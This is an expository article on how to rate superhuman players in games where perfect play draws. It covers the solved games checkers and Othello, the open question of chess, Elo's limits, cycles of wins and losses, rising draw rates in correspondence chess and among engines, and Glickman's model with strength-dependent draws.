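# Measuring superhuman skill when perfect play in the task produces ties

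## Games that end in a tie under best play, and how strength is rated

Chess, checkers and Othello are two-player board games with no chance or hidden information, and each game ends in a win for one side or a draw. In checkers and Othello, and almost certainly in chess, a player who makes no mistakes can always avoid losing, so two such players always draw. The best chess programs now draw most of their games against each other from the ordinary starting position, so the score gives little information about which program is better. Any test with a maximum score has some version of this problem, but people have studied it longest in board games, where the theory is also cleanest.

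### Perfect play

Tic-tac-toe is small enough to check by hand. If X starts in the top-left corner, O can draw only by taking the centre. If O takes the top-right corner instead, X takes the bottom-left corner, threatening to complete the left column, and O has to block on the middle-left square. X then takes the bottom-right corner, which threatens both the diagonal and the bottom row, and O can block only one.

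The game-theoretic value of a position is the result (win, draw or loss) it leads to if both sides play perfectly, meaning that neither makes a move that worsens the result they can force. In tic-tac-toe, the empty board is a draw, and so is the board with one X in a corner. If O then replies wrongly, the value becomes a win for X, though X still has to find the winning moves. A mistake can worsen the value for the player who makes it, but no move can improve it, because the value already assumes the best available move.

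These values are calculated by working backwards from the finished boards, whose results are plain. One step earlier, the player to move has a win if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, a loss if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent, and a draw otherwise. This step is repeated back to the empty board. The same method applies in principle to any finite game of this kind. A theorem that goes back to Ernst Zermelo's 1913 work on chess leaves three possibilities for such games: the first player can force a win, the second player can force a win, or each can force at least a draw. It does not determine which of the three holds for a given game. Tic-tac-toe has 765 possible positions, by the count in Kenneth Chang's news report on the checkers proof, so the calculation is trivial, but for larger games it may be infeasible.

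Researchers distinguish three degrees of solving a game, set out in *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch, Björnsson and colleagues, 2007). A game is ultra-weakly solved when the value of the starting position is known but a strategy for achieving it is not. Hex, a connection game, is a win for the first player, but nobody knows a winning strategy for large boards. Uri Blass gave another example in *Chess is a Draw* (2024), a thread on a forum for chess programmers. A contest of two chess games in which each player has White once must be tied under perfect play, whatever the value of chess itself, but knowing this does not help anyone find a good move. A game is weakly solved when both its value and a strategy that secures that value from the start are known. It is strongly solved when the value of every position that can arise is known.

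### Two proved draws: checkers and Othello

Checkers, as played on an 8 × 8 board in North America and Britain, has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions. Schaeffer and colleagues worked on the game almost continuously from 1989, using dozens of computers, and in 2007 announced that they had weakly solved it, showing that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw.

The team that solved checkers worked backwards to compute the exact value of every position with ten or fewer pieces, about 39 trillion in all. They also searched forwards from the opening, following each line of play until it reached that database or was decided earlier. The forward search could leave out most of the game. Black moves first in checkers and has seven possible first moves. For one of them, 09-13 in the standard numbering of the squares, the team dealt with every White reply and proved an exact draw. For the other six, they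 needed to show only that Black cannot win, which takes only one White reply that secures at least a draw. White's other replies cannot help Black, because White is free to avoid them.

That economy also limits what the proof covers. The team lists 19 openings of three moves each. Seven are exact draws and one is a loss for Black. The other eleven are proved only to be "at most a draw", so Black might draw or lose. Schaeffer and colleagues also warn that if one side makes a losing mistake, their proof tree may not show the other side how to win. Every value in the ten-piece database is exact, but with more pieces on the board the guarantee is only that the program never loses from the starting position with either colour.

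Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, reached the same kind of result for Othello, a game of about 10²⁸ positions in which players flip each other's discs and the player with more discs at the end wins. Takizawa first listed the 2,958,551 positions with 50 empty squares, ten moves into the game, counting mirror images once and leaving out positions without a legal move. Short computer searches estimated the result of each. Takizawa then picked 2,587 positions whose estimated results, if correct, meant the starting position was a draw, and proved all 2,587 estimates correct. This required solving about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares, using a modified version of Edax, a strong Othello program. The searches covered roughly 1.5 × 10¹⁸ positions in total.

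The resulting player looks up its moves in a table while more than 36 squares are empty, then uses Edax for the rest of the game, and it never loses. Takizawa also proved that it wins if the opponent makes any move in the opening outside a short list. If the opponent blunders later, the player is guaranteed at least a draw but may miss the win.

A program that nobody can beat may still not be a perfect player in the sense defined above, because it may settle for a draw when an opponent's mistake has given it a winning position. Takizawa suggests the name "semi-strong solving" for creating software that always makes the best move, even after an opponent's mistake, and leaves this to future work.

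### Chess: almost certainly a draw, still unproved

Schaeffer and colleagues estimated that chess has between 10⁴⁰ and 10⁵⁰ positions, roughly the square of the number for checkers, and expected it to stay unsolved for a long time. Takizawa thought chess might be the next great game to be solved, but that solving it might take theoretical breakthroughs as well as faster machines. Complete results for chess exist only for endings with few pieces, in databases called tablebases.

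No proof of the value of chess under best play had appeared by the autumn of 2026. In September, Elon Musk predicted on social media that "chess will be fully solved one day". Dornbusch (2026), in *Elon Musk affirme que les échecs seront « entièrement résolus »*, responded that "solved" has a much stricter meaning in game theory than in ordinary speech. The same month, Seven (2026), in *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games*, proved a theorem about the value of chess but did not determine that value.

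Seven shows that the value of chess does not depend on the rule that lets either side claim a draw once a position has come up three times. A player who can force a win can do so without any position occurring twice. The rule is therefore not what makes chess a draw, although a player in trouble can often save a game by repeating moves.

The argument uses another rule, which limits how long a chess game may go on without a capture or a pawn move. After fifty of these quiet moves by each side, a player may claim a draw, and after seventy-five the game ends automatically. Suppose a counter tracks the quiet moves. Each position that a player can win has a highest counter reading at which the win is still possible, and the player can always choose a move that would win even at that reading. If the player does this, each quiet move leads to a position whose highest reading is larger by at least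 one. A series of quiet moves therefore can't return to its starting position, because that position's highest reading would have to be larger than itself. A series that includes a capture or a pawn move can't return either, because those moves can't be undone. The result holds for any fixed limit on quiet moves, but Seven notes that changing the limit might change the value.

The belief that chess is a draw rests on experience. Players and programmers have searched for a winning method for White with enormous computing power and have found none. Larry Kaufman, one of the developers of the chess program Komodo, put the probability of a draw at 99.9999999% or more in the 2024 forum thread, while doubting that any general reasoning could establish it. Other contributors argued that balanced games tend to be draws as a matter of principle, and pointed to Othello. Kaufman called Othello's draw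 a coincidence: a final score of 33 discs to 31 would have surprised nobody. Kaufman also thought that White might well have a forced win in chess under several changes of rule, such as a ban on repetition and a win for the side that delivers stalemate. (A ban obliges the defender to find a new move, which is a harsher change than merely dropping the draw by repetition, so Seven's theorem does not contradict this.)

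Kaufman's position seems right. Experts also predicted the draws in checkers and Othello before anyone proved them, which is some evidence for it. But a strong program's evaluation is not a proof. In Othello, Takizawa spent much of the computation on positions in which one side appeared clearly ahead, and a few of them were very slow to resolve, perhaps because the program's estimates had systematic errors in unusual positions. The missing proof matters less for measuring skill, because if the best players draw nearly all their games, their results no longer separate them, whether or not there is an undiscovered winning line.

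### Engines and the Elo scale

An engine is a program that plays a game. A chess engine typically looks ahead through moves and replies and evaluates the positions it reaches in units of a pawn, where +1.00 means White has an advantage of very roughly one extra pawn. These evaluations are estimates, so two engines may disagree about a position even though its game-theoretic value is fixed. Two engines come up often in work on this subject. Stockfish relies on very fast search, while Leela Chess Zero (Leela) examines far fewer positions with a larger neural network that learned by playing against itself.

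Chess and checkers engines passed the best humans in the 1990s. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a 1997 match. In checkers, Marion Tinsley lost only three games between 1950 and 1991, but Schaeffer and colleagues judge that their program Chinook was much stronger than every human player by 1996. Measuring how far ahead the engines are requires a scale.

The usual one is the Elo rating, a number fitted to results so that the difference between two players predicts their average score against each other. Arpad Elo, an American physics professor, designed it for the United States Chess Federation, which adopted it in 1960; FIDE, the international chess federation, followed in 1970. A win counts as one point, a draw as half a point and a loss as nothing. If player A has a rating d points above player B, then A's expected score per game is

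E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Take a match of 100 games that ends 59–41. The winner's average score is 0.59, and solving the formula for d gives

d = 400 × log₁₀(0.59 / 0.41) ≈ 63.

Going the other way, a lead of 63 points gives 10^(−63/400) ≈ 0.696, and 1/1.696 ≈ 0.59. Some other conversions:

| Rating lead | Expected score of the stronger player |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% |
| 10 | 51.4% |
| 63 | 59.0% |
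| 100 | 64.0% |
| 200 | 76.0% |
| 400 | 90.9% |
| 800 | 99.0% |

The formula has no finite answer for a player who wins every game, and gives zero for two players who draw every game.

After each game, a player's new rating is the old one plus K × (actual score − expected score), where K is a constant that sets the size of the steps. FIDE uses K = 10 for its top players. In December 2026, according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026), Magnus Carlsen led the world list with 2804 points, and Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura were each 12 points behind. Carlsen's expected score against either of them is 0.517, so a draw would lower his rating by about 0.17 points.

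Elo's own version used the normal (bell-shaped) distribution instead of the logistic curve in the formula above. The two differ only slightly for small leads; the normal version gives a 63-point lead an expected score of 58.8%. *New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians* (Szczecinski, 2026) shows why the logistic curve is the more natural choice. In games that end only in a win or a loss, it makes the update rule match a standard statistical procedure, which shifts the ratings after each game in the direction that makes the observed result more probable.

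Szczecinski points out that Elo designed his rating system for games with draws but did not specify a probability model for them. Counting a draw as half a point is a scoring convention, and the formula predicts only an average score, not how that score divides into wins, draws and losses. A player who scores 59–41 gets a rating lead of 63 points whether the score came from 59 wins and 41 losses or from 18 wins, 82 draws and no losses.

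Only rating differences within one group of players have meaning, because adding 500 points to every rating in the group leaves every prediction unchanged. Two groups that never play each other have no common zero, so subtracting a human's rating from an engine's is unreliable. CCRL (2026), a team of testers who play engines against one another, rated Stockfish 17.1 at 3792 on its blitz list in May. Subtracting Carlsen's 2804 leaves 988 points, which the formula converts to an expected score of 99.7% for the engine, or about one draw and 149 losses for the human in 150 games. That conclusion may not be far wrong, but no chain of games connects the two lists, and CCRL's blitz games are much faster than the classical games behind Carlsen's FIDE rating. Even CCRL's own lists do not share a scale. Its March 2026 update rates Stockfish 18 at 4103 in a form of chess with a shuffled back row of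 pieces. Matches in which the engine gives up material or thinking time offer a more direct comparison with humans.

An opening book is a set of fixed starting positions or first moves that the players must use. Without one, two engines might play nearly the same game again and again. Checkers tournaments have long chosen the first three moves at random because players found the standard start "boring". CCRL uses general books of up to 12 moves, and White does better from the resulting positions. Over the 1.96 million games behind its May list, White scored 54.6%, an advantage of about 32 rating points. Testers cancel that advantage with a game pair, two games from the same starting position with the sides exchanged.

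## What "stronger" can mean when neither side has to lose

Two programs that draw every game get the same score, but they may still differ as players. A match score mixes together at least four abilities:

- Soundness: never making a losing mistake, meaning a move that turns a drawn or won position into a lost one.
- Exploitation: scoring well against opponents who do make mistakes.
- Technique: winning good positions and saving bad ones.
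- Efficiency: reaching the same quality of play with less time or computation.

A player who improves usually improves in all four abilities, so a single number is often good enough. The clearest examples of a player having one ability without another come from small games.

### Unbeatable players that do not win

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who picks each move at random with equal chances breaks even on average against every opponent, however strong or weak. Against someone who always plays rock, for example, the player wins a third of the rounds and loses a third.

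*RoShamBo Programming Competition* (Billings, 1999) announced a contest between rock-paper-scissors programs. It barred the random player, adding that nobody should want to enter it anyway because it was sure to finish in the middle of the table. Billings planned two formats. The round robin counted the margin of each match, which favoured programs that took the most from weak opponents. The other format eliminated the lowest finishers until only the strongest remained, which favoured a program that could beat every rival by a little. The *Frequently Asked Questions* of RPS Contest, a later contest site, likewise reports that random play wins about half its matches, while the top entries win 80% to 90%.

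Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023), in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors*, measured the two abilities separately for 43 programs, most of them from Billings's contest. Each match had 1,000 rounds, and a program's score was its wins minus its losses. One measure was a program's average score against the whole field. The other was its loss to the opponent that did best against it, a rough measure of how exploitable it was. The random player lost the least to its worst opponent, 1.2 points, but its expected average is zero. A program called Phasenbott averaged 232 points and lost 112 to its worst opponent, while one called Shofar averaged 152 and lost only 17. Which of the two is better depends on the opponents they will face. The contest winner, Greenberg, did well on both measures, averaging 288 and losing at most 4, so the two abilities don't always conflict.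 Lanctot and colleagues argue that neither measure is generally enough alone.

Rock-paper-scissors is an extreme case because the random player never reaches a position where it can force a win. In chess or checkers, a perfect player wins whenever an opponent's mistake allows it. But when several moves keep the draw, perfect play doesn't determine which one to choose, and that choice affects how often an opponent makes a mistake.

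### Three equal openings in tic-tac-toe

X can open tic-tac-toe in a corner, in the centre or on an edge. All three openings lead to a draw with perfect play, but the second player faces very different problems after each. After a corner opening, only a reply in the centre keeps the draw, as Gardner points out in *The Enduring Appeal of Tic-Tac-Toe*, an adaptation of a 1957 magazine column. After a centre opening, any corner keeps the draw and any edge loses. After an edge opening, the centre, the two neighbouring corners and the opposite edge keep the draw, and the other four squares lose.

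*Evaluation and Tic-Tac-Toe*, a post on a forum for Go players, counts only two losing replies to an edge opening, but the two far corners also lose. If X opens at the top middle and O replies at the bottom left, X takes the top-left corner, threatening the top row, and O has to block at the top right. X then takes the centre, which blocks O's diagonal and threatens both the middle column and the other diagonal.

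Suppose three perfect players, who differ only in their opening move, each play X against an opponent who chooses the first reply at random and plays perfectly from then on. The player who opens in a corner wins seven games in eight and draws the eighth, while the other two win half and draw half. The gap is much smaller against an opponent who plays every move at random, because that opponent keeps making mistakes that soon turn even drawn positions into won ones. The last column gives the share of games X wins against this opponent with the best choice of drawing moves throughout.

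| Opening | Replies that hold | Replies that lose | Score against one random reply, then perfect play | Wins against fully random play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | 1 | 7 | 93.75% | 99.5% |
| Centre | 4 | 4 | 75% | 99.0% |
| Edge | 4 | 4 | 75% | 98.7% |

A score of 93.75% corresponds to an Elo lead of 470 points, and a score of 75% to a lead of 191. Two players who would always draw with each other would therefore be rated about 280 points apart if testers used only their games against the opponent who errs once.

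Sometimes the best way to beat a weak opponent is to make a move that would lose against perfect play. Gardner describes a novice who opens at the bottom middle and a machine that replies in the top-right corner. The reply loses to only one of the novice's seven possible moves, the bottom-right corner. Gardner expects the novice to prefer the middle-left square, which seems to set up two traps. The machine then takes the bottom-right corner itself, the novice has to block the right-hand column, and the machine wins by taking the centre. A machine that plays this way can be beaten, but it may beat more novices than a perfect machine does.

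Designers of strong programs also have to choose between playing well against the best possible opponent and exploiting a weaker one. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) describes Obscuro, a superhuman program for Fog of War chess, a variant that hides part of the board from each player. Obscuro aims for the first. In one position, this means a gamble that wins immediately at least half the time against any opponent. A quieter line would probably win more often against a much weaker player, but Obscuro is designed not to adjust to its opponent. Leela, by contrast, has an optional setting that steers towards an opponent's errors. In ordinary chess, *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) concludes that engine evaluations often have limited practical value for human players. Two moves with the same evaluation may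 not be equally hard to answer.

### Technique and efficiency

The programs from the checkers and Othello proofs can guarantee at least a draw from the starting position, but they may miss a win after an opponent blunders.

The other half of technique is saving bad positions, which perfect play does not require. Every move in a lost position has the same value, a loss, so a perfect player may choose any of them, but a good practical player chooses the move that makes the win hardest for the opponent to find.

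Efficiency matters because most engines play better when they search longer. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) estimated the strength of KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, at several search budgets. With no search, playing the move its neural network prefers, KataGo was about as strong as a top-100 European player. At 4,096 visits per move (a visit is roughly one position examined) it was much stronger than the best humans, and at ten million it was stronger still. A claim about KataGo's strength should therefore specify the search budget. Time limits matter in the same way for two engines that always choose the same moves, one in a second and the other in an hour. They draw with each other when both have plenty of time, and the faster one has an advantage only on a shorter clock.

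### Do draws show equal strength?

The argument from draws to equal strength has three steps:

1. A and B have drawn all their games, so they would go on drawing.
2. Players who always draw with each other would score equally well against anyone else.
3. Players who score equally well against everyone are equally strong.

How confident we can be that the players would keep drawing depends partly on the number of games. After 100 draws in 100 independent games, the true share of decisive games could still be as high as about 3%, at the 95% confidence level. A player who won all of those decisive games would score 51.5%, a lead of about 10 Elo points. The games may also not be independent. If two engines play nearly the same game each time, their repeated draws are only about as much evidence as one draw.

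Two players who draw with each other can still score differently against others, as the three tic-tac-toe players show. The same is true in rock-paper-scissors, where the random player breaks even with both Greenberg and the program that always plays rock. But against the field, Greenberg gains 288 points per match on average, while the program that always plays rock loses 610.

Two sound players will always draw if the starting position is a draw, but a draw doesn't prove that either player is sound. If O answers a corner opening badly and X overlooks the win, the game can still end in a tie, and two weak programs that always choose the same moves could repeat that game forever. In practice, draws become more common as players get stronger, so a long run of them is some evidence of soundness.

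The last step of the argument holds only if "equally strong" means equal scores under the conditions of the test. Two engines may score the same against every opponent from the ordinary starting position and still score differently when they start a pawn down, which may seldom happen in their own games. One may also need ten times as much computation as the other. A long series of draws from varied positions shows only that neither player can often beat the other under those conditions.

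### When results do not form a ladder

A rating list also assumes that one number per player is enough. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) show in *On the Limitations of Elo* that this assumption can fail even when there is a clear best player. Suppose the first of three players scores 55% against each of the other two, and the second scores 95% against the third. Over 100 games per pairing, the first player collects 110 points and the second 140. The Elo fit then ranks the second player highest, although the first outscores both opponents head-to-head. In the terms used here, the first player is hard to beat and the second is better at exploitation.

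Bertrand and colleagues propose giving each player two numbers, a strength u and a "consistency" v. The probability that player i beats player j is the logistic function of vᵢ × vⱼ × (uᵢ − uⱼ). A player with high consistency beats weaker players more reliably and loses more reliably to stronger ones. If every player has the same consistency, the formula reduces to Elo's.

Two numbers used in this way still produce a ranking, because the player with the higher u is always the favourite. But no ranking can represent a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, claim that in games people play for enjoyment, such cycles are common at middling strength and become rarer towards both perfect play and the worst possible play. A plot of such a game, with strength as height and the amount of cycling as width,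 looks like a spinning top.

Czarnecki and colleagues prove that very long cycles exist by constructing players that identify themselves to each other. Each player encodes its own number in its early moves. Both then consult the same table, which lists who should win, and play on to produce that result. This method can produce any pattern of wins and losses, including a cycle, as long as the game leaves room to send the code before the result is settled. Tic-tac-toe has room for 47 such players, and Go for at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰. But these players lose on purpose when the table requires it. Czarnecki and colleagues place them in the wide middle of the spinning top and concede that humans are unlikely to play like that, so the proof gives little evidence about cycles among serious competitors.

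Their experiments give more direct evidence on the claim. For each of several small games, including Connect Four, tic-tac-toe and Go on 3 × 3 and 4 × 4 boards, they created about 1,000 players from standard search programs by varying the search depth and the random choices. They set some of these players to play for a loss. The researchers played all of them against each other, found the mixture of players that no single player beats on average, set its members aside as the top group, and repeated the procedure on the rest. A large group means that it takes many styles to cover one another's weaknesses. The groups were largest at middling strength and shrank towards the top.

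These results depend on which players are in the sample. Czarnecki and colleagues say that their method does not guarantee an even spread of strategies. They included 900 players from the training of AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, and warn that the result describes AlphaStar's training more than StarCraft itself. Another test avoids sampling by covering every tic-tac-toe strategy that searches to a given depth. In that test, the lower bound on the length of the longest cycle falls rapidly as the search gets deeper, but this does not prove that the cycles themselves get shorter.

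Human games show a similar shape. Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, analysed over a billion online games and found that cycles of three peak at ratings between 1300 and 1700 and fade above that. They treated bands of ratings as players, so the averages hide cycles among individuals, whether within a band or across bands. Where two bands had not met, they filled the gap with the Elo formula, which cannot produce a cycle. Such gaps are most likely at the thinly populated ends of the scale, where they found few cycles. *JiangJun* (2023) reports the same pattern for human games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess. Bertrand and colleagues studied individual players, using a database of strong chess games from the website Lichess. Among pairs who had met more than 80 times, the results fitted a single ranking.

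When perfect play leads to a draw, perfect players cannot form a cycle, because players who never lose cannot beat one another. It is uncertain whether cycles occur just below that level, among players who are extremely strong but not perfect.

Wang and colleagues found a cycle in Go, in which KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs easily beat an opponent trained specifically against KataGo, and that opponent beats KataGo. Training the opponent took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman search budget, and 72% when KataGo used ten million visits per move, by luring KataGo into losing a large ring-shaped group of stones. KataGo's developer later added such games to its training, but *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) found that a newly tuned opponent still won 56% of games at 65,536 visits.

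Wang and colleagues present their result as evidence against the idea that comparisons among highly capable players are mostly free of cycles. The result limits that idea but is compatible with much of the spinning-top picture. Strong players produced by general training or practice do seem to rank roughly from weakest to strongest. A specialist built to attack one of them is outside that population and can beat a player far above its own general level. So a high rating earned against ordinary opponents is weak evidence of soundness, and superhuman play may still be far from perfect.

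### Which ability each kind of test measures

Testers have several ways to get information when ordinary games keep ending in draws. Most engines improve with more search, so each result also depends on the time or computation allowed.

| Method | What it mainly measures |
|---|---|
| Starting from unbalanced openings | Technique: one side tries to win a good position and the other to save a bad one |
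| Counting results by game pair | The same ability as the starting positions test, with less random noise |
| Giving up material | Exploitation, since the stronger side needs its opponent to make mistakes |
| Giving up thinking time | Efficiency |
| Changing the rules so that ties are rare | Soundness, but in a different game |
| Scoring moves against known best play | Soundness, and technique where the positions include wins |

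## Why stronger players draw more often

In chess, the draw rate, or share of games that end in a draw, rises with the strength of the players and can reach 100% between the best engines. Draw saturation occurs when strong players draw nearly all their games with one another, so the results barely show which of them is stronger.

If the starting position is a draw, as almost everyone believes it is in chess, any game in which neither player makes a losing mistake ends in a draw. Suppose each side makes 60 moves, and every move has the same small chance of being a losing mistake.

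| Chance that a move is a losing mistake | Games with no losing mistake |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 29.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 88.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 98.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% |

Real mistakes cluster in difficult positions, so these numbers are only illustrative. The right-hand column gives a minimum draw rate, since opponents sometimes fail to punish a mistake. The first tenfold cut in mistakes raises that minimum by 59 percentage points, and the last raises it by about one. Two engines that differ tenfold in accuracy can therefore produce almost the same results.

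At weak levels, draws can come more from unpunished mistakes than from the absence of mistakes. *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look* (2026) reports games between copies of Stockfish set to play below full strength. The draw rate was 18.8% at a strength setting of 1320, 12.7% at 2000 and 24.2% at 2500. Of the 113 draws at the lowest setting, 46 ended because neither side had enough pieces left to win, and 35 reached the experiment's limit of 150 moves a side. Both players were probably missing wins. An earlier run with different software had only 1.1% draws at the lowest setting, so these figures are a poor guide to the exact rate, but the draw rate need not rise steadily from the bottom of the scale.

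### Human games

When Wilhelm Steinitz beat Johannes Zukertort for the world title in 1886, 75% of their 20 games had a winner. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) notes that fewer than 25% of the classical (slow) games in Magnus Carlsen's five title matches had a winner, and attributes the difference to modern players making far fewer mistakes.

The largest body of evidence on human games comes from *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (Ben-Moshe and Genesove, 2026), which analysed 3.9 million classical tournament games from 2015 to 2023. Before the Covid pandemic, equally rated opponents drew about 27% of their games at a rating of 1700, 30% at 2000 and 40% at 2300. Opponents of unequal strength drew less often. When their ratings averaged 2300 but differed by 200 points, they drew 26% to 32% of their games, depending on whether the stronger player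 had White.

The draw rate then jumped from about 24% before the pandemic to about 28% after it, while the distribution of ratings hardly moved. The same pairs of players, with the same colours, also drew about four percentage points more often than before. Ben-Moshe and Genesove link the jump to Stockfish 12, a free engine released in September 2020 that was much stronger than its predecessor and gave players better analysis to study at home. They have no record of who used the engine or how, and the pandemic came at the same time, so the cause remains an inference. But the pattern fits an improvement that most players shared. Ratings depend only on differences between players, so they don't reflect a shared improvement, but the draw rate can rise with it, which makes the draw rate a rough sign of the absolute level of play.

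Human draw rates depend on incentives as well as skill. *Asymmetric reformulation of draw rules in chess* (2026) puts the draw rate at up to 65–75% for elite humans and 95% for top engines, and argues that professionals often value safety above winning. It reports notably fewer draws in recent events where a win is worth much more than a draw, such as the 2026 Candidates Tournament, which selects the challenger for the world title.

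### Correspondence chess

In correspondence chess, players may spend days or weeks on a move and may consult engines. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) runs the world championship. The first final began in 1950, and results since then show saturation developing over seventy years. The figures for the first 32 finals come from the Correspondence Chess League of America (CCLA), and the figure for the 33rd follows from Tani (2025), *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*.

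| Final | Years | Draw rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1950–53 | 25.9% |
| 10th | 1978–84 | 43.3% |
| 16th | 1999–2004 | 54.4% |
| 20th | 2004–11 | 67.6% |
| 26th | 2010–15 | 82.4% |
| 30th | 2017–19 | 93.4% |
| 32nd | 2020–22 | 87.5% |
| 33rd | 2022–25 | 92.6% |

The draw rate began rising long before engines were useful to strong players, so engines can't be the whole explanation. Since becoming useful, they have probably contributed by raising the standard of play and by making the finalists more alike.

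Even the remaining wins are weak evidence of skill. The lower draw rate in the 32nd final came mostly from one player who seems to have forfeited nearly all his games. The Spectator excluded those games and a win caused by an apparent clerical error, and counted one ordinary decisive game in the other 120. Jon Edwards, who won the title, spent thousands of hours trying to win a single game and failed.

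In the 33rd final, 126 games ended in draws. The other ten counted as wins because one player, the former champion Aleksandr Dronov, died during the event. The ten players credited with those wins drew all their other games and shared the title. Dronov had 16 opponents, so the other six must have drawn every game and missed the title. The champions presumably finished ahead of those six because their games against Dronov were unfinished when he died.

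The 34th final began in December 2024 with 15 players and 105 games. According to *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2026), 54% of the games had finished by August 2026, all of them draws. The finished games may not be representative, because two players can agree to a draw at any time, while a player with the better position has a reason to continue.

The finals include a few dozen specialists at most. *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* (Glickman, 2025) covers the whole federation, with 392,658 games by 8,976 players between January 2016 and March 2022. Top-rated players drew about 95% of their games with one another, and weaker players drew far less often. In the 17,414 of these games that Glickman used to check predictions, the draw rate was 47% when White was in the weakest third of the sample (below about 2100), 78% in the middle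 third and 87% in the strongest third (above about 2380). The rise appears to level off slightly at the top, where most games are already draws.

### Engines from the ordinary starting position

*TCEC 21 superfinal opening PGN available* (Noomen, 2021) describes two matches between the chess engines Leela and Stockfish, played around the end of 2020. Jeroen Noomen chooses openings for the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), a long-running online contest, but these matches took place outside it. In one, the engines played from the ordinary starting position without an opening book, and all 100 games were draws. In the other, they started from more or less balanced opening lines, and each engine won two games and drew the remaining 96.

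The match played from balanced opening lines had a few wins, but it is better evidence of saturation than the match played without an opening book. The games without a book may have been much alike, and Noomen calls them predictable and without winning chances. Balanced lines force some variety, and the engines still drew 96% of those games.

The result held up with later versions. In May 2024, posts in the forum thread *Chess is a Draw* reported that a TCEC bonus match between the same two engines also ended with 100 draws in 100 games. In TCEC's main final that season, the engines had to play chosen openings, and Stockfish won with 31 wins, 17 losses and 52 draws, according to *Season 26 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2024). The engines could therefore still beat each other, but they seldom got the chance from the ordinary starting position.

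### Glickman's model

Statisticians have long had models that, unlike Elo's formula, give draws their own probability. The best known is Roger Davidson's 1970 extension of the Bradley–Terry model, which, like Elo, bases the odds of winning on the difference between the players' strengths. But in Davidson's model, two equal players draw equally often whether they are beginners or champions.

Mark Glickman, a Harvard statistician, removed this restriction. Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, starts from players i and j with strengths θᵢ and θⱼ, whose average is m = (θᵢ + θⱼ)/2. Each result has a weight:

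- i wins: exp(θᵢ + w)
- draw: exp(β₀ + (1 + β₁) × m)
- j wins: exp(θⱼ − w)

The probability of a result is its weight divided by the sum of the three weights. The term w is the advantage of moving first, which equals (α₀ + α₁ × m)/4 when i has White and the negative of that when i has Black. β₀ sets the general frequency of draws, and β₁ sets how fast draws increase with strength. If α₁ and β₁ are both zero, the model becomes an older one in which neither draws nor White's advantage depends on the level of play. The formula rating = 1500 + 173.72 × θ converts strengths to the familiar scale.

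For two players of the same strength θ, and leaving White's advantage out, the weights for a win and a loss are both exp(θ), and the weight for a draw is exp(β₀ + θ + β₁ × θ). Dividing all three by exp(θ) leaves 1, 1 and exp(β₀ + β₁ × θ), so

P(draw) = 1 / (1 + 2 × exp(−β₀ − β₁ × θ)).

Glickman fitted the model to 24,888 games played from 2006 to 2019 at the US Open, a large annual tournament open to players of all levels. The full version fitted better than five simpler ones. Its estimate of β₁ was 0.120, clearly above zero, so stronger players did draw more. White won an estimated 54.5% of the decisive games between equal players of average strength. The evidence that White's advantage grows with strength is much weaker, as Glickman says, and *Tied Pools and Drawn Games* (2025) disputes whether his chart of master games is convincing evidence of any first-move effect.

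The fitted draw probability rose much more steeply with rating in correspondence games. Glickman treated each player's strength as uncertain and let it drift from one three-month period to the next. He ran the rating system through 20 periods and chose the β₀, β₁ and drift that best predicted the results of the next five, which gave β₀ = 0.353 and β₁ = 0.570. At a rating of 1500, θ is 0 and the formula gives a draw probability of 1/(1 + 2 × 0.702) = 0.416. At 2500, θ is 5.756 and the probability is 1/(1 + 2 × 0.026) = 0.950.

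| Rating of both players | US Open, best fit | Correspondence, best fit | Correspondence, values adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1500 | 23.8% | 41.6% | 60.0% |
| 2000 | 30.6% | 78.6% | 71.0% |
| 2500 | 38.4% | 95.0% | 80.0% |

The US Open and the ICCF use separate rating scales, so a row does not compare players of the same ability. The table shows how much faster draws increase with rating in correspondence play than at the US Open.

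### Why the federation turned down the best fit

The ICCF asked Glickman for a new system in 2021 because Elo ratings had stagnated at the top, but its officials thought members would reject the ratings from the best-fitting version. Many players rated 2400 and above would have jumped past 3000, a rating that humans rarely reach in slow chess. The fitted drift, equivalent to about 80 rating points every three months, also made the ratings too volatile.

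The other difficulty was how the system treated draws. A rating changes according to the gap between the actual score and the expected one. Suppose a player correctly rated 2500 draws with a player correctly rated 2300. Elo's formula gives the favourite an expected score of 0.76, so a draw falls 0.26 short. Under the best-fitting values, the favourite wins only 6% of such games, draws 92% and loses 2%. The expected score is then 0.52, so a draw falls only 0.02 short and the rating barely changes. This made the system of little use to a federation whose top players draw almost all their games. The same values also gave too much weight to draws between average players.

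The high ratings have a related cause. In Glickman's model, the odds of winning rather than losing depend on the difference in strength, regardless of the draw rate. When nearly all games are draws, a large difference in strength can therefore produce only a small difference in score. With the model's best-fitting values, an opponent who beats a 2500 player in half their games and draws the rest would need a rating of about 5400, though this extrapolates far beyond any data.

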